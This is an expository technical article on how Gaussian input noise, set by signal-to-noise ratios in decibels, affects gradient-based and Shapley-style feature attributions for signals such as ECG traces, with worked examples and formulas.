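# How Gaussian input noise at set signal-to-noise ratios affects gradient-based and Shapley-style feature attribution

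## Feature attribution and the ways noise can change it

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. They give each input feature a score, called an attribution, that represents how much the feature contributed to the output. Researchers compute these scores for images, text, tables and signals, including medical recordings. Recordings also contain noise from sensors and surroundings, which researchers often imitate with Gaussian noise by adding a random value from a bell-shaped distribution to each measurement. If different features then get the highest scores, either the model's behavior or the explanation has changed, and finding out which takes some care.

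Six methods recur in tests on signals: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling. They share a small set of concepts.

### A model, an input and a baseline

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) describes a clinician who receives a model's classification of a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) and wants to know which parts of the trace the model used. Ten seconds of one ECG channel, at 500 readings a second, give an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of $n = 5{,}000$ voltages. The trained model $f$ turns this input into one number, such as the probability of a particular heart disorder. An attribution method returns a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ with one score per reading, which is positive if the reading pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down.

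A contribution only makes sense in comparison with something, so Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution relative to a baseline $x'$. This is a reference input that stands for "no information", which might be a black picture for an image or a flat line for a heartbeat trace. The choice is partly a matter of judgment. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which presents DeepLIFT, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they got sensible results both from the average frequencies of the four letters and from averaging over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Because a new baseline can change the scores while the model and the trace stay the same, a noise experiment needs to hold the baseline fixed.

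### The gradient and completeness

The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$, each of which measures how fast the output changes as reading $i$ changes. This makes the gradient a natural starting point for attribution, but it only describes how $f$ behaves very close to $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-input example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so the gradient at the input $x = 2$ is zero. A gradient-only method would therefore give no credit to the one feature that caused the whole rise.

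Completeness rules this out. It is the property that attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

In the example, the single feature must receive a score of 1. The DeepLIFT paper calls the same property "summation-to-delta", and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls it "local accuracy". When a method averages over several baselines, the scores sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean output over those baselines (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024).

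Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores for a given output and baseline, but noise can still change how that sum is divided among the input features. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 for the clean trace and 0.1 for the flat-line baseline, so the scores sum to 0.8. If noise lowers the first output to 0.7, the scores must sum to 0.6. If the output stays at 0.9, the scores still sum to 0.8, but credit could move from the tall spike of the heartbeat to the quiet stretch after it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many divisions are possible because a model has many input features and only one output to divide among them.

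### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is one way of choosing a division. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it splits a joint gain among players. In attribution the players are features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that keep their real values while the others take baseline values, and $v(S)$ is the model's output on that mixed input. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

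where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In other words, the Shapley value is the average effect of switching a feature from its baseline value to its real value, over every order in which one could switch the features.

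Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Switching on $x_1$ first leaves the output at 0, and switching on $x_2$ then raises it to 1, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets all of it. Averaging the two orders gives each feature ½. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from baseline to input, gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along that line. Both answers satisfy completeness, and they regard a preference for either as somewhat subjective.

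An exact Shapley calculation for the ECG trace would involve $2^{5000}$ coalitions. Software has to approximate, and several methods do so by random sampling.

### What the six methods need

The table draws on Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* and Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of an open-source library that contains all six methods.

| Method | Access to the model | Reference input | Same answer twice on the same input? |
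|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | One baseline | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | A modified backward pass through the network | One baseline | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | A modified backward pass through the network | A set of baselines | Yes, if the set stays the same |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients | A set of baselines | No, it samples baselines and points at random |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | A baseline or a background dataset | No, unless it evaluates every coalition |
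| Shapley value sampling | Outputs only | A baseline, usually zero | No, it samples feature orders at random |

KernelSHAP has two entries under "reference input" because implementations differ. Captum accepts a baseline, while the SHAP library takes a background dataset and fills in the missing features from it. Fixing the random seed can make a sampling method repeatable, but the result is still only one of many that the method could have produced. The number of samples can also be small. Captum's defaults are 25 for *KernelShap* and *Shapley Value Sampling* and 5 for GradientSHAP, which are low for a trace of 5,000 readings.

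### Three sources of change

Attributions for a clean trace and a noisy copy of it may differ because the model's output changed. A linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, shows this most clearly. The attribution of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so noise of size $\varepsilon_i$ on that feature changes its score by $w_i \varepsilon_i$, and the model's output changes by the sum of these amounts. The new scores correctly describe the new output. Stability under noise is therefore not always desirable, since a method that kept the old scores here would break completeness.

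The attribution can also change when the output does not. If noise changes the input of the earlier minimum function from $(1.0, 1.1)$ to $(1.1, 1.0)$, the output stays at 1. Integrated gradients moves all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$, while the Shapley values remain at ½ each. Both methods are applied to the same function and inputs, so the difference comes from how they assign credit.

Deep networks show similar effects on real data. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) took an image and a copy with Gaussian noise too faint for a person to see, then moved from one to the other in small steps. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated widely. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) describe the same effect in consecutive video frames of an athlete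 lifting a barbell, where the gradient changed much faster than the network's prediction. They call this the "shattered gradient" effect and warn that explanations built directly on such gradients will fluctuate too.

The remaining source is estimator randomness, meaning variation from the method's own sampling while the input and the model stay the same. It can be large even without added noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP explanations of a model that had refused a loan with high confidence. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another run, on the same model and applicant, ranked three entirely different features highest: savings, checking account status and credit history. A researcher who had added noise between those two runs could easily have attributed the difference to the noise. The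 study used tables with 8 to 16 features, so the size of the effect may not carry over to long signals.

In *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025) added Gaussian noise of many sizes to inputs and measured the spread of the resulting explanations. If input noise were the only cause, the spread should fall towards zero as the noise does. For KernelSHAP it levelled off, which they attribute to the method's sampling. If so, comparing one clean run of KernelSHAP with one noisy run at very low noise mostly measures the method's own sampling variation. Levelling off does not prove that sampling is responsible, because gradient methods with no random component also levelled off on images of handwritten digits. That plateau disappeared when the researchers removed the ReLU from the network.

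The simplest safeguard for a sampling method is to run it repeatedly on the clean trace and measure how much its attributions vary. Separating the effects of the model from those of the attribution method is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical evaluation they could think of could distinguish between problems with the model, problems with the attribution method and artefacts of altering the data, so they started from formal properties such as completeness.

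### Fixed-model and retrained-model tests

Experiments also differ in whether the model stays the same. In a fixed-model test, the researcher trains $f$ once and compares its attributions for $x$ with its attributions for $x$ plus noise. A clinician can use the result to judge whether the explanation would have highlighted the same part of the heartbeat if the recording had been worse. However, if $f$ was trained on clean traces, its output can change because noisy inputs differ from the training data, rather than because noise has hidden anything the model relies on.

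In a retrained-model test, the researcher trains a new model on noisy data at each noise level and explains that model. Wei and colleagues did this for all six methods, using three types of network trained on a synthetic dataset at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15 and 10 decibels, where a lower number means more noise. They kept each network's training settings the same as for clean data. This test shows how well a method finds the inputs that matter to a model trained on noisy data. It avoids the unfamiliar-input problem, but both the data and the model change with the noise level.

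Retraining alone can change feature attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment without input noise in which 50 models shared the same training data and test set and differed only in their random seeds. The order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs. Coarser summaries may be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps vary between training runs, but finds that correlations between the rankings of image regions in different models' maps stayed largely stable across seeds. A test that retrains models therefore needs several per noise level, including several trained on clean data, to show that noise caused a difference.

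Wei and colleagues themselves object to the retraining in ROAR, an earlier evaluation method that removes the inputs an attribution marks as important and then trains a new model without them. They argue that this evaluates the new model, not the one that made the original prediction. The same objection applies to using a noise test on retrained models as evidence about one deployed model. An attribution method could do well at 10 decibels after retraining and still give erratic explanations when a model trained on clean traces receives a noisy trace.

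### Noise in the input and speckle in the map

"Noise" can also refer to graininess in the attribution map itself. Attribution maps of images often have high scores on scattered pixels that seem unrelated to the object, and researchers call these maps noisy even when the input is clean. "Speckle" is a less confusing name for this graininess.

Smilkov and colleagues list several possible explanations for speckle. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, the gradient may be a poor measure of importance (for instance where the output has flattened out), or the derivatives may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They favour the last explanation, which fits their experiment with the faintly altered image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether speckle encodes real features of the model or only reflects limits of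 the attribution method.

Adding noise to the input can even reduce speckle. Smilkov and colleagues propose SmoothGrad, which makes many noisy copies of an image, computes a map for each and averages the maps. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values generally worked well, with little visible gain beyond 50 copies. The speckle falls because the maps are averaged, but a noisy ECG recording contains only one random sample of noise, and the clinician has no clean trace from which to make 50 noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues also found that training a network on noisy images made its maps less speckled, so in a retrained-model test the maps may look cleaner as the data get worse.

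## Setting Gaussian noise by a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels

Researchers can only repeat or compare noise tests if they know how much noise each one added. For signals, they usually state the amount as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Power here means the average of the squared values, so a trace with readings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ has power

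$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2$$

The square root of $P$ is the root-mean-square (RMS) value, which describes the typical size of a reading. Most papers give the SNR in decibels (dB), using the formula in PyTorch's *audio data augmentation tutorial*:

$$\mathrm{SNR_{dB}} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

Each 10 dB increase multiplies the ratio of signal power to noise power by ten. At 0 dB the signal and the noise have equal power, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger.

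### From decibels to noisy readings

Rearranging the formula gives the noise variance $\sigma^2$ for a chosen SNR:

$$\sigma^2 = P \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/10}$$

To add noise to an ECG trace of 5,000 readings at 10 dB, a researcher would then:

1. Measure the power of the clean trace. If its RMS value is 0.2 millivolts, $P = 0.04$.
2. Compute the noise variance, which is $0.04 \times 10^{-1} = 0.004$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is therefore about 0.063 millivolts.
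3. Draw 5,000 independent values from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. Add one value to each reading.
5. Divide $P$ by the mean square of the values actually added, convert the result to decibels and compare it with the target.

*Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses the same formula for signals such as radio, at signal-to-noise ratios from 100 dB down to −10 dB. At −10 dB, the noise has ten times the power of the signal.

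The last step is necessary because a random draw rarely has exactly the intended power. With $n$ independent values, the achieved SNR typically misses the target by about $6.1/\sqrt{n}$ dB. That is less than 0.1 dB for 5,000 readings, but about 1.3 dB for a series of only 24 readings, the length of the shortest single-channel series among the public datasets that Wei and colleagues used. PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise* removes this error by rescaling the noise after drawing it. The function multiplies the noise vector by

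$$a = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{\lVert \text{noise} \rVert^2} \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/10}}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of squares, so the achieved SNR matches the target exactly.

Checking the result also catches larger mistakes. MATLAB's *awgn* function, which adds white Gaussian noise, uses a signal power of 1 unless the user supplies another value or asks for a measurement. For the ECG trace above, requesting 10 dB with the default setting would produce noise with a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.004, so the actual SNR would be −4 dB.

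By fixing the random seed, a researcher can give every attribution method the same noise draw, so differences between methods do not come from different noise. A single draw may still be unusual. *ARTA* (2026), which tests how well models detect anomalies in noisy time series, averages five runs when comparing results across SNR levels.

Because power is the square of amplitude, $\sigma$ as a share of the signal's RMS value is $10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$:

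| SNR | Signal power divided by noise power | σ as a share of the signal's RMS value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 10,000 | 1% |
| 30 dB | 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 20 dB | 100 | 10% |
| 15 dB | 31.6 | 17.8% |
| 10 dB | 10 | 31.6% |
| 5 dB | 3.2 | 56.2% |
| 0 dB | 1 | 100% |
| −10 dB | 0.1 | 316% |

Going from 20 dB to 10 dB therefore makes the typical noise value about three times as large.

### Which power to measure

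Two tests at 10 dB can add very different amounts of noise, because the signal power $P$ depends on what the researcher counts as signal. Wei and colleagues do not say how they measured signal power in their noise test.

One choice is whether to subtract the signal's mean before calculating its power. Suppose a thermometer gives readings around 20 degrees that fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The mean square is 401, while the variance, which leaves out the constant part, is 1. At 20 dB, using the mean square gives noise with a standard deviation of about 2 degrees, twice that of the fluctuations, while using the variance gives 0.1 degrees. If a model classifies the series by its fluctuations, using the mean square makes the test far harsher than a reader would expect at 20 dB.

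Software usually keeps the mean by default. Metrax, a library of evaluation measures, uses the mean square unless the user sets an option called `zero_mean`, and Lightning AI's *Signal-to-Noise Ratio (SNR)* has the same option. A four-value example in the Lightning AI documentation has an SNR of 16.2 dB, which would fall to 13.7 dB if the means were subtracted. Filtered ECG traces often have a mean close to zero, and then the choice makes little difference.

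Another choice is whether to measure power for each channel, for each sample or for the whole dataset. When set to measure signal power, the MATLAB function computes one value across all channels of a multichannel signal. If a recording has two channels with RMS values of 1 and 0.1, their average power is 0.505, so a 10 dB test adds noise with a variance of 0.0505 to both. The strong channel then has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 13 dB and the weak one about −7 dB. Attributions might move away from the weak channel because it received much more noise relative to its size. Measuring each channel separately would put both at 10 dB, although channels in real sensors do not necessarily have equal signal-to-noise ratios.

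Padding can also change the noise level. Doubling a trace's length with zeros halves its mean square, which makes the noise 3 dB weaker than intended. The PyTorch function has an argument for marking which part of each signal is not padding.

Even when measured carefully, the mean square may be a poor measure of signal strength in heartbeat recordings. PhysioNet's *nst*, a program that adds noise to ECG recordings, instead bases signal power on the QRS complex, the tall spike in each heartbeat. It measures the peak-to-peak height of the first 300 normal spikes, drops the largest and smallest 5%, averages the rest, squares the average and divides by 8. For a sine wave, this gives the ordinary mean-square power. PhysioNet's reason is that a program's ability to find heartbeats usually depends on the size of the spikes, which the mean square of the whole trace doesn't measure well. For example,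 a faster heart rate raises the mean square even if the spikes stay the same size, because there are more of them per second.

The two definitions can give considerably different results. If the ECG trace with an RMS value of 0.2 millivolts has spikes 1 millivolt high, the PhysioNet method gives a signal power of 0.125 instead of 0.04, so at 10 dB, $\sigma$ would be 0.112 millivolts instead of 0.063. When PhysioNet applied its definition to older noisy recordings, the two channels of a single recording typically differed by 5 to 7 dB.

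All these calculations treat the original recording as clean, but real recordings already contain noise. If a trace contains noise at 20 dB and a researcher adds the same amount again, the true SNR is about 17 dB. PhysioNet recommends starting with recordings that a program can analyse with few or no errors, so that later errors can be attributed to the added noise. An attribution test could likewise start with traces that the model classifies correctly.

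### Normalisation and correlated noise

Many researchers normalise each trace before giving it to a model, often by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they add noise after this step, the signal power is 1 and they can take $\sigma$ directly from the table. If they add noise first, it increases the standard deviation, so normalisation divides by a larger number and the underlying signal ends up about 5% smaller at 10 dB and 29% smaller at 0 dB.

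The SNR is the same in both cases, because normalisation shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. However, the model receives a weaker heartbeat, which could change its attributions even if the noise had no effect. Reusing the clean trace's mean and standard deviation avoids this problem in an experiment. A hospital would have no clean trace, so normalising the noisy trace may be the more realistic test.

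The procedure above draws each noise value independently, so one reading's noise gives no information about the next. Engineers call this white noise. Real disturbances are often correlated over time. PhysioNet provides recordings of slow baseline drift, muscle activity and electrode motion, and notes that the last is usually the most troublesome for ECG software because it can closely resemble a heartbeat.

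How much noise a model can remove depends on whether the noise is correlated across readings. Averaging 100 neighbouring readings cuts the standard deviation of white noise by a factor of ten, which raises the SNR by 20 dB if the signal stays constant over those readings. The same averaging barely reduces a slow drift. A network that combines many readings could therefore perform well with white noise at 0 dB and badly with drift at the same SNR, and its attributions might also differ between the two.

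Usable noise levels also vary between fields. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, simulated electrical recordings of the brain at −3.5 to −23 dB. Most of their noise was pink, with more power at low frequencies. At −23 dB the noise had about 200 times the power of the signal, yet their network still distinguished four types of brain response with 73.7% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. The network had 250 readings from each of 62 channels, which probably helped. Noise at 10 dB would be very mild by that study's standards, so "high noise" means little without the type of signal and the accuracy of the model.

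### Fixed SNR and fixed σ

Instead of fixing the SNR, a researcher can add noise with the same $\sigma$ to every sample. The two approaches are equivalent only if all the samples have the same power. Consider two ECG traces with RMS values of 0.1 and 0.4 millivolts:

| Trace | σ at a fixed SNR of 10 dB | SNR at a fixed σ of 0.063 mV |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.1 mV) | 0.032 mV | 4 dB |
| Strong (0.4 mV) | 0.126 mV | 16 dB |

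A fixed $\sigma$ better matches a sensor with a constant level of electronic noise. It distorts weak traces most, so a low average agreement between clean and noisy attributions may come mainly from them. A fixed SNR gives every trace the same relative noise level and makes it easier to compare datasets recorded in different units. But it also gives the strong trace four times as much noise as the weak one, which few real sensors would do.

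Baer (2026) gives an example with fixed noise in *xaitimesynth*, a Python package that generates time series with events at known positions so that researchers can check attributions against them. The background noise has $\sigma = 1$ in both classes. One class contains a smooth pulse and the other an oscillation, each with an amplitude of 3 and lasting 30% of the series. A pulse and an oscillation of equal amplitude generally have different average power, so the classes have different SNRs despite having the same noise level.

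Fixing the SNR can create a different problem when the model trains on noisy data. If one class has stronger signals, its samples also receive stronger noise, even in stretches where nothing relevant happens, and the model could learn to recognise the class from the noise level. Baer warns about this kind of shortcut, in which a model uses accidental statistical differences between classes instead of the intended event. An attribution method that scored the empty stretches highly would then describe the model correctly, but a test based on the event's known position would count those scores as errors.

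Noise can also vary within a single sample. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), which examines how stable explanations are in business decision systems, adds noise $\epsilon\,|x_i|\,z_i$ to each numerical feature $x_i$, where $z_i$ is a standard Gaussian value. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the expected noise power corresponds to an overall SNR of 20 dB. On an ECG trace, this noise would fall almost entirely on the spikes, whereas white noise at 20 dB would affect the spikes and the readings near zero equally. Proportional noise therefore tests whether attribution stays on a spike when its shape changes, and white noise also tests whether attribution shifts to the readings near zero.

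### A short event in a long signal

An SNR for the whole trace may not show how noisy the important part is. In the synthetic data of Wei and colleagues, for example, each channel is a slow wave of 500 steps, and bursts of 100 steps at higher frequencies determine the class. Suppose, for illustration, that the slow wave has an amplitude of 1 and the burst an amplitude of 0.5.

A sine wave of amplitude $A$ has power $A^2/2$, so the slow wave has power 0.5. The burst has power 0.125 while it lasts. It covers a fifth of the trace, so it adds 0.025 to the average, and the total comes to 0.525. At an overall SNR of 10 dB, the noise variance is 0.0525. Within its own window, the burst therefore has an SNR of

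$$10 \log_{10}\frac{0.125}{0.0525} \approx 3.8 \text{ dB}$$

The typical noise value is about 65% of the burst's RMS value, compared with 31.6% for the trace as a whole. In general,

$$\mathrm{SNR_{event}} = \mathrm{SNR_{overall}} + 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{event}}}{P_{\text{total}}}$$

where $P_{\text{event}}$ is the event's power within its own window. In this example the last term is −6.2 dB at every noise level, so overall SNRs of 20 and 15 dB become 13.8 and 8.8 dB for the burst.

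The slow wave affects how much noise is added to the burst, even though it does not determine the class. Doubling the wave's amplitude to 2 raises the total power to 2.025. At 10 dB overall, the burst's own signal-to-noise ratio then falls to about −2.1 dB, although the burst has not changed. Attributions might stay on the burst in the original dataset but scatter in the one with the larger slow wave, and both tests would be labelled "10 dB".

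An event's own SNR can also be higher than the overall SNR. If Baer's oscillation is a sine wave, its power is 4.5 within its window and 1.35 averaged over the whole series. With noise of variance 1, the overall SNR is 1.3 dB and the event's own SNR is 6.5 dB. Researchers can report both figures when they know the event positions. For real ECG recordings, the PhysioNet definition is a partial substitute because it measures the part of the heartbeat that detectors rely on.

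### Noise levels in other units

Some papers give noise as a fraction $\epsilon$ of the signal's standard deviation. *Multi-scale Fusion Fault Diagnosis Method Based on Two-Dimensionaliztion Sequence in Complex Scenarios* (2023), a paper on detecting faults in machines, gives a formula for converting a noise percentage:

$$\mathrm{SNR_{dB}} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

Noise with a standard deviation 1% of the signal's gives an SNR of 40 dB, 5% gives 26 dB and 50% gives 6 dB. This conversion uses signal power with the mean removed. If the researcher includes a large constant part in the signal power, the same noise gives a higher SNR.

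When a paper gives noise as a fraction of the range of values, the conversion to decibels also depends on how the values are distributed. For example, if pixel values were spread evenly over their range, their standard deviation would be 29% of the range, and SmoothGrad's usual noise of 10% to 20% of the range would correspond to about 9 to 3 dB.

"SNR" sometimes means a ratio of amplitudes rather than powers. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), for example, divides the mean of a sound representation by the standard deviation of the noise. An amplitude ratio of 10 would correspond to 20 dB, whereas a power ratio of 10 is 10 dB. Using the mean works for sound energies, which are positive, but would give an SNR of roughly zero for an ECG trace centred on zero, however clean it was.

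In image tests, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, use "SNR" for a mixing weight $\alpha$ that multiplies the signal, while $1 - \alpha$ multiplies the background. If the two have equal power before mixing, the SNR in decibels is

$$20 \log_{10}\frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

A weight of 0.5 is then 0 dB, and a weight of 0.03, one of their settings, is about −30 dB. SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit for speech processing, converts in the opposite direction, from decibels to weights. At 10 dB, its code multiplies the clean signal by about 0.76 before adding the noise. In a test with a fixed model, this scaling alone could change the attributions. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, it would shrink every score by about 24%. Adding noise without scaling the signal avoids this problem.

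*ChaosMining* (2024) uses "low SNR" to mean that irrelevant features greatly outnumber useful ones, as when only one of ten audio channels contains the spoken command, so its SNR has no equivalent in decibels.

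## Input noise in gradients and integrated gradients

Integrated gradients multiplies each input's difference from the baseline by an average gradient, and input noise can change both. In the linear model described earlier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so noise changes only the difference and adds $w_i \varepsilon_i$ to the score $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The plain gradient, which measures sensitivity rather than contribution, is the list of weights, so noise doesn't change it.

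### How often noise reverses a ranking

Consider a linear model with weights $w = (2, 1)$, an input $x = (1, 1.5)$ and a baseline of zero. The clean scores are 2 and 1.5, so the first feature ranks higher by 0.5. After adding noise, the gap is

$$0.5 + 2\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$$

If both noise values have standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the gap has standard deviation $\sqrt{5}\,\sigma$. The order reverses when the gap falls below zero, which happens with probability $\Phi(-0.5/(\sqrt{5}\,\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The signal power is $(1^2 + 1.5^2)/2 = 1.625$, which gives:

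| SNR | σ | Standard deviation of the gap | Probability of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.127 | 0.285 | 4% |
| 15 dB | 0.227 | 0.507 | 16% |
| 10 dB | 0.403 | 0.901 | 29% |

The baseline affects these probabilities even though it doesn't appear in the noise term. With a baseline of $(0, 1)$, the clean scores are 2 and 0.5, which triples the gap between them and lowers the probability of reversal at 10 dB from 29% to 5%. An input that equals its baseline has a clean score of zero, but noise can still give it a large score if its weight is large.

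### Why a model can stay accurate while its attributions degrade

Suppose a linear model adds up 100 inputs, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 1. The clean output is 100, and with a baseline of zero each input gets a score of 1. At 10 dB, the noise on each input has a variance of 0.1. The output contains the sum of 100 independent noise values, which has a variance of 10, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

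$$10 \log_{10}\frac{100^2}{10} = 30 \text{ dB}$$

Each attribution still has a signal-to-noise ratio of only 10 dB, because the noise in the other inputs doesn't cancel the noise in its own. The output has a higher ratio because the 100 contributions all have the same sign, while the noise values partly cancel. With $n$ inputs, the power of the summed signal grows with $n^2$ and the power of the summed noise only with $n$.

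If the model chooses between two classes by checking whether the output exceeds 50, noise would have to move the output by nearly 16 standard deviations to change the decision, so in practice the model would never make a mistake. If one of the inputs is 1.2 instead of 1, it is the most important, but noise can push any of the other 99 above it, and it keeps the top rank in only about 4% of noise draws. Measuring accuracy would therefore show no effect of noise, even though noise almost always changes which input ranks first.

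Summing the attributions over a window of $m$ inputs raises the signal-to-noise ratio to $10 + 10\log_{10} m$ dB, which is 20 dB for 10 inputs and 30 dB for all 100. The 30 dB figure equals the output's ratio, as completeness requires. For an ECG trace, a score for each heartbeat could therefore be reliable even when the scores for single readings are not, but it would not show which readings within the beat mattered.

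As with averaging neighbouring readings, the gain would largely disappear for slow baseline drift. The scores in the window also need to have mostly the same sign, or the signal cancels too, and the researcher has to add the signed scores rather than their absolute values. In a stretch of 10 readings with a true value of zero and a weight of 1, the signed scores at this noise level sum to zero on average, but their absolute values sum to about 2.5, a quarter of the score of a window that matters.

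### Noise switches ReLU units

In a nonlinear network, noise can also change the gradient. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space, so its gradient is constant inside each region. When noise pushes a unit's input past zero, the unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps. The boundary where this happens is called a kink.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network of two units:

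$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The second unit is on only when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. At the input $(1, 0.99)$ both units are on, and the gradient is $(1.41, 0)$. If noise changes the input to $(0.99, 1)$, the second unit switches off and the gradient becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$. The second feature goes from having no importance to having as much as the first, while the output falls by only 0.5%, from 1.414 to 1.407.

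A deep network has many such units, and noise can switch a large number of them at once. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can change between inputs connected by a path of constant output. The limit depends on the sizes of the network's weights and the number of kinks along the path, but not directly on the amount of noise, so even a tiny disturbance can cause a full jump in the gradient if it crosses one kink. This may explain why Chiaburu and colleagues' results for gradient methods showed a plateau that disappeared without the ReLU.

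### The integrated-gradients algorithm

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Software replaces the integral with a sum over $M$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tfrac{m}{M}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

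To explain one output, a researcher would:

1. Choose a baseline $x'$ and a number of steps $M$. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, use 50.
2. Create $M$ inputs at equal intervals along the line from $x'$ to $x$.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at each of them.
4. Average the $M$ gradients separately for each input feature.
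5. Multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.
6. Check that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and increase $M$ if they don't.

In a noise experiment, the researcher repeats these steps for the noisy input with the same baseline and output class. If the noise changes the predicted class and the software automatically explains the new prediction, the two sets of scores describe different outputs.

Writing $\bar g_i$ for the average gradient along the path, the change in a score splits into two parts:

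$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x + \varepsilon) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \varepsilon_i\,\bar g_i(x + \varepsilon) + (x_i - x'_i)\bigl[\bar g_i(x + \varepsilon) - \bar g_i(x)\bigr]$$

The first part is the noise multiplied by the average gradient, or $w_i \varepsilon_i$ in a linear model. The second part comes from the change in the average gradient. Averaging along the path can reduce the second part but does not remove $\varepsilon_i$ from the first.

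### What averaging along the path smooths

Averaging works well if the gradient fluctuates independently from one point on the path to the next. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) simulated this case in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*. They added Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to the gradients of three simple functions, and the integrated-gradients scores had a variance of about 0.01. Because they added noise to the gradients rather than the inputs, the experiment concerns only the second part of the change.

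They also propose giving less weight to gradients near the baseline, which reduced the variance to a third of that of ordinary integrated gradients. But the method loses standard completeness, and part of the reduction comes from shrinking the scores. When the gradient is constant, as in their linear test function, the weights halve the score but only reduce the standard deviation to 58% of its former value, so the noise becomes about 15% larger relative to the score. The weighting could still help when the useful gradients are concentrated near the input.

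In real networks, the fluctuations are often not independent. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) compared an image classifier's gradients at different points on the path and found that they tended to point in similar directions, so errors on irrelevant pixels accumulated instead of cancelling. In one image, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradients there were still large. Positive and negative contributions from different pixels offset each other, as completeness requires, but individual pixels could still receive large scores.

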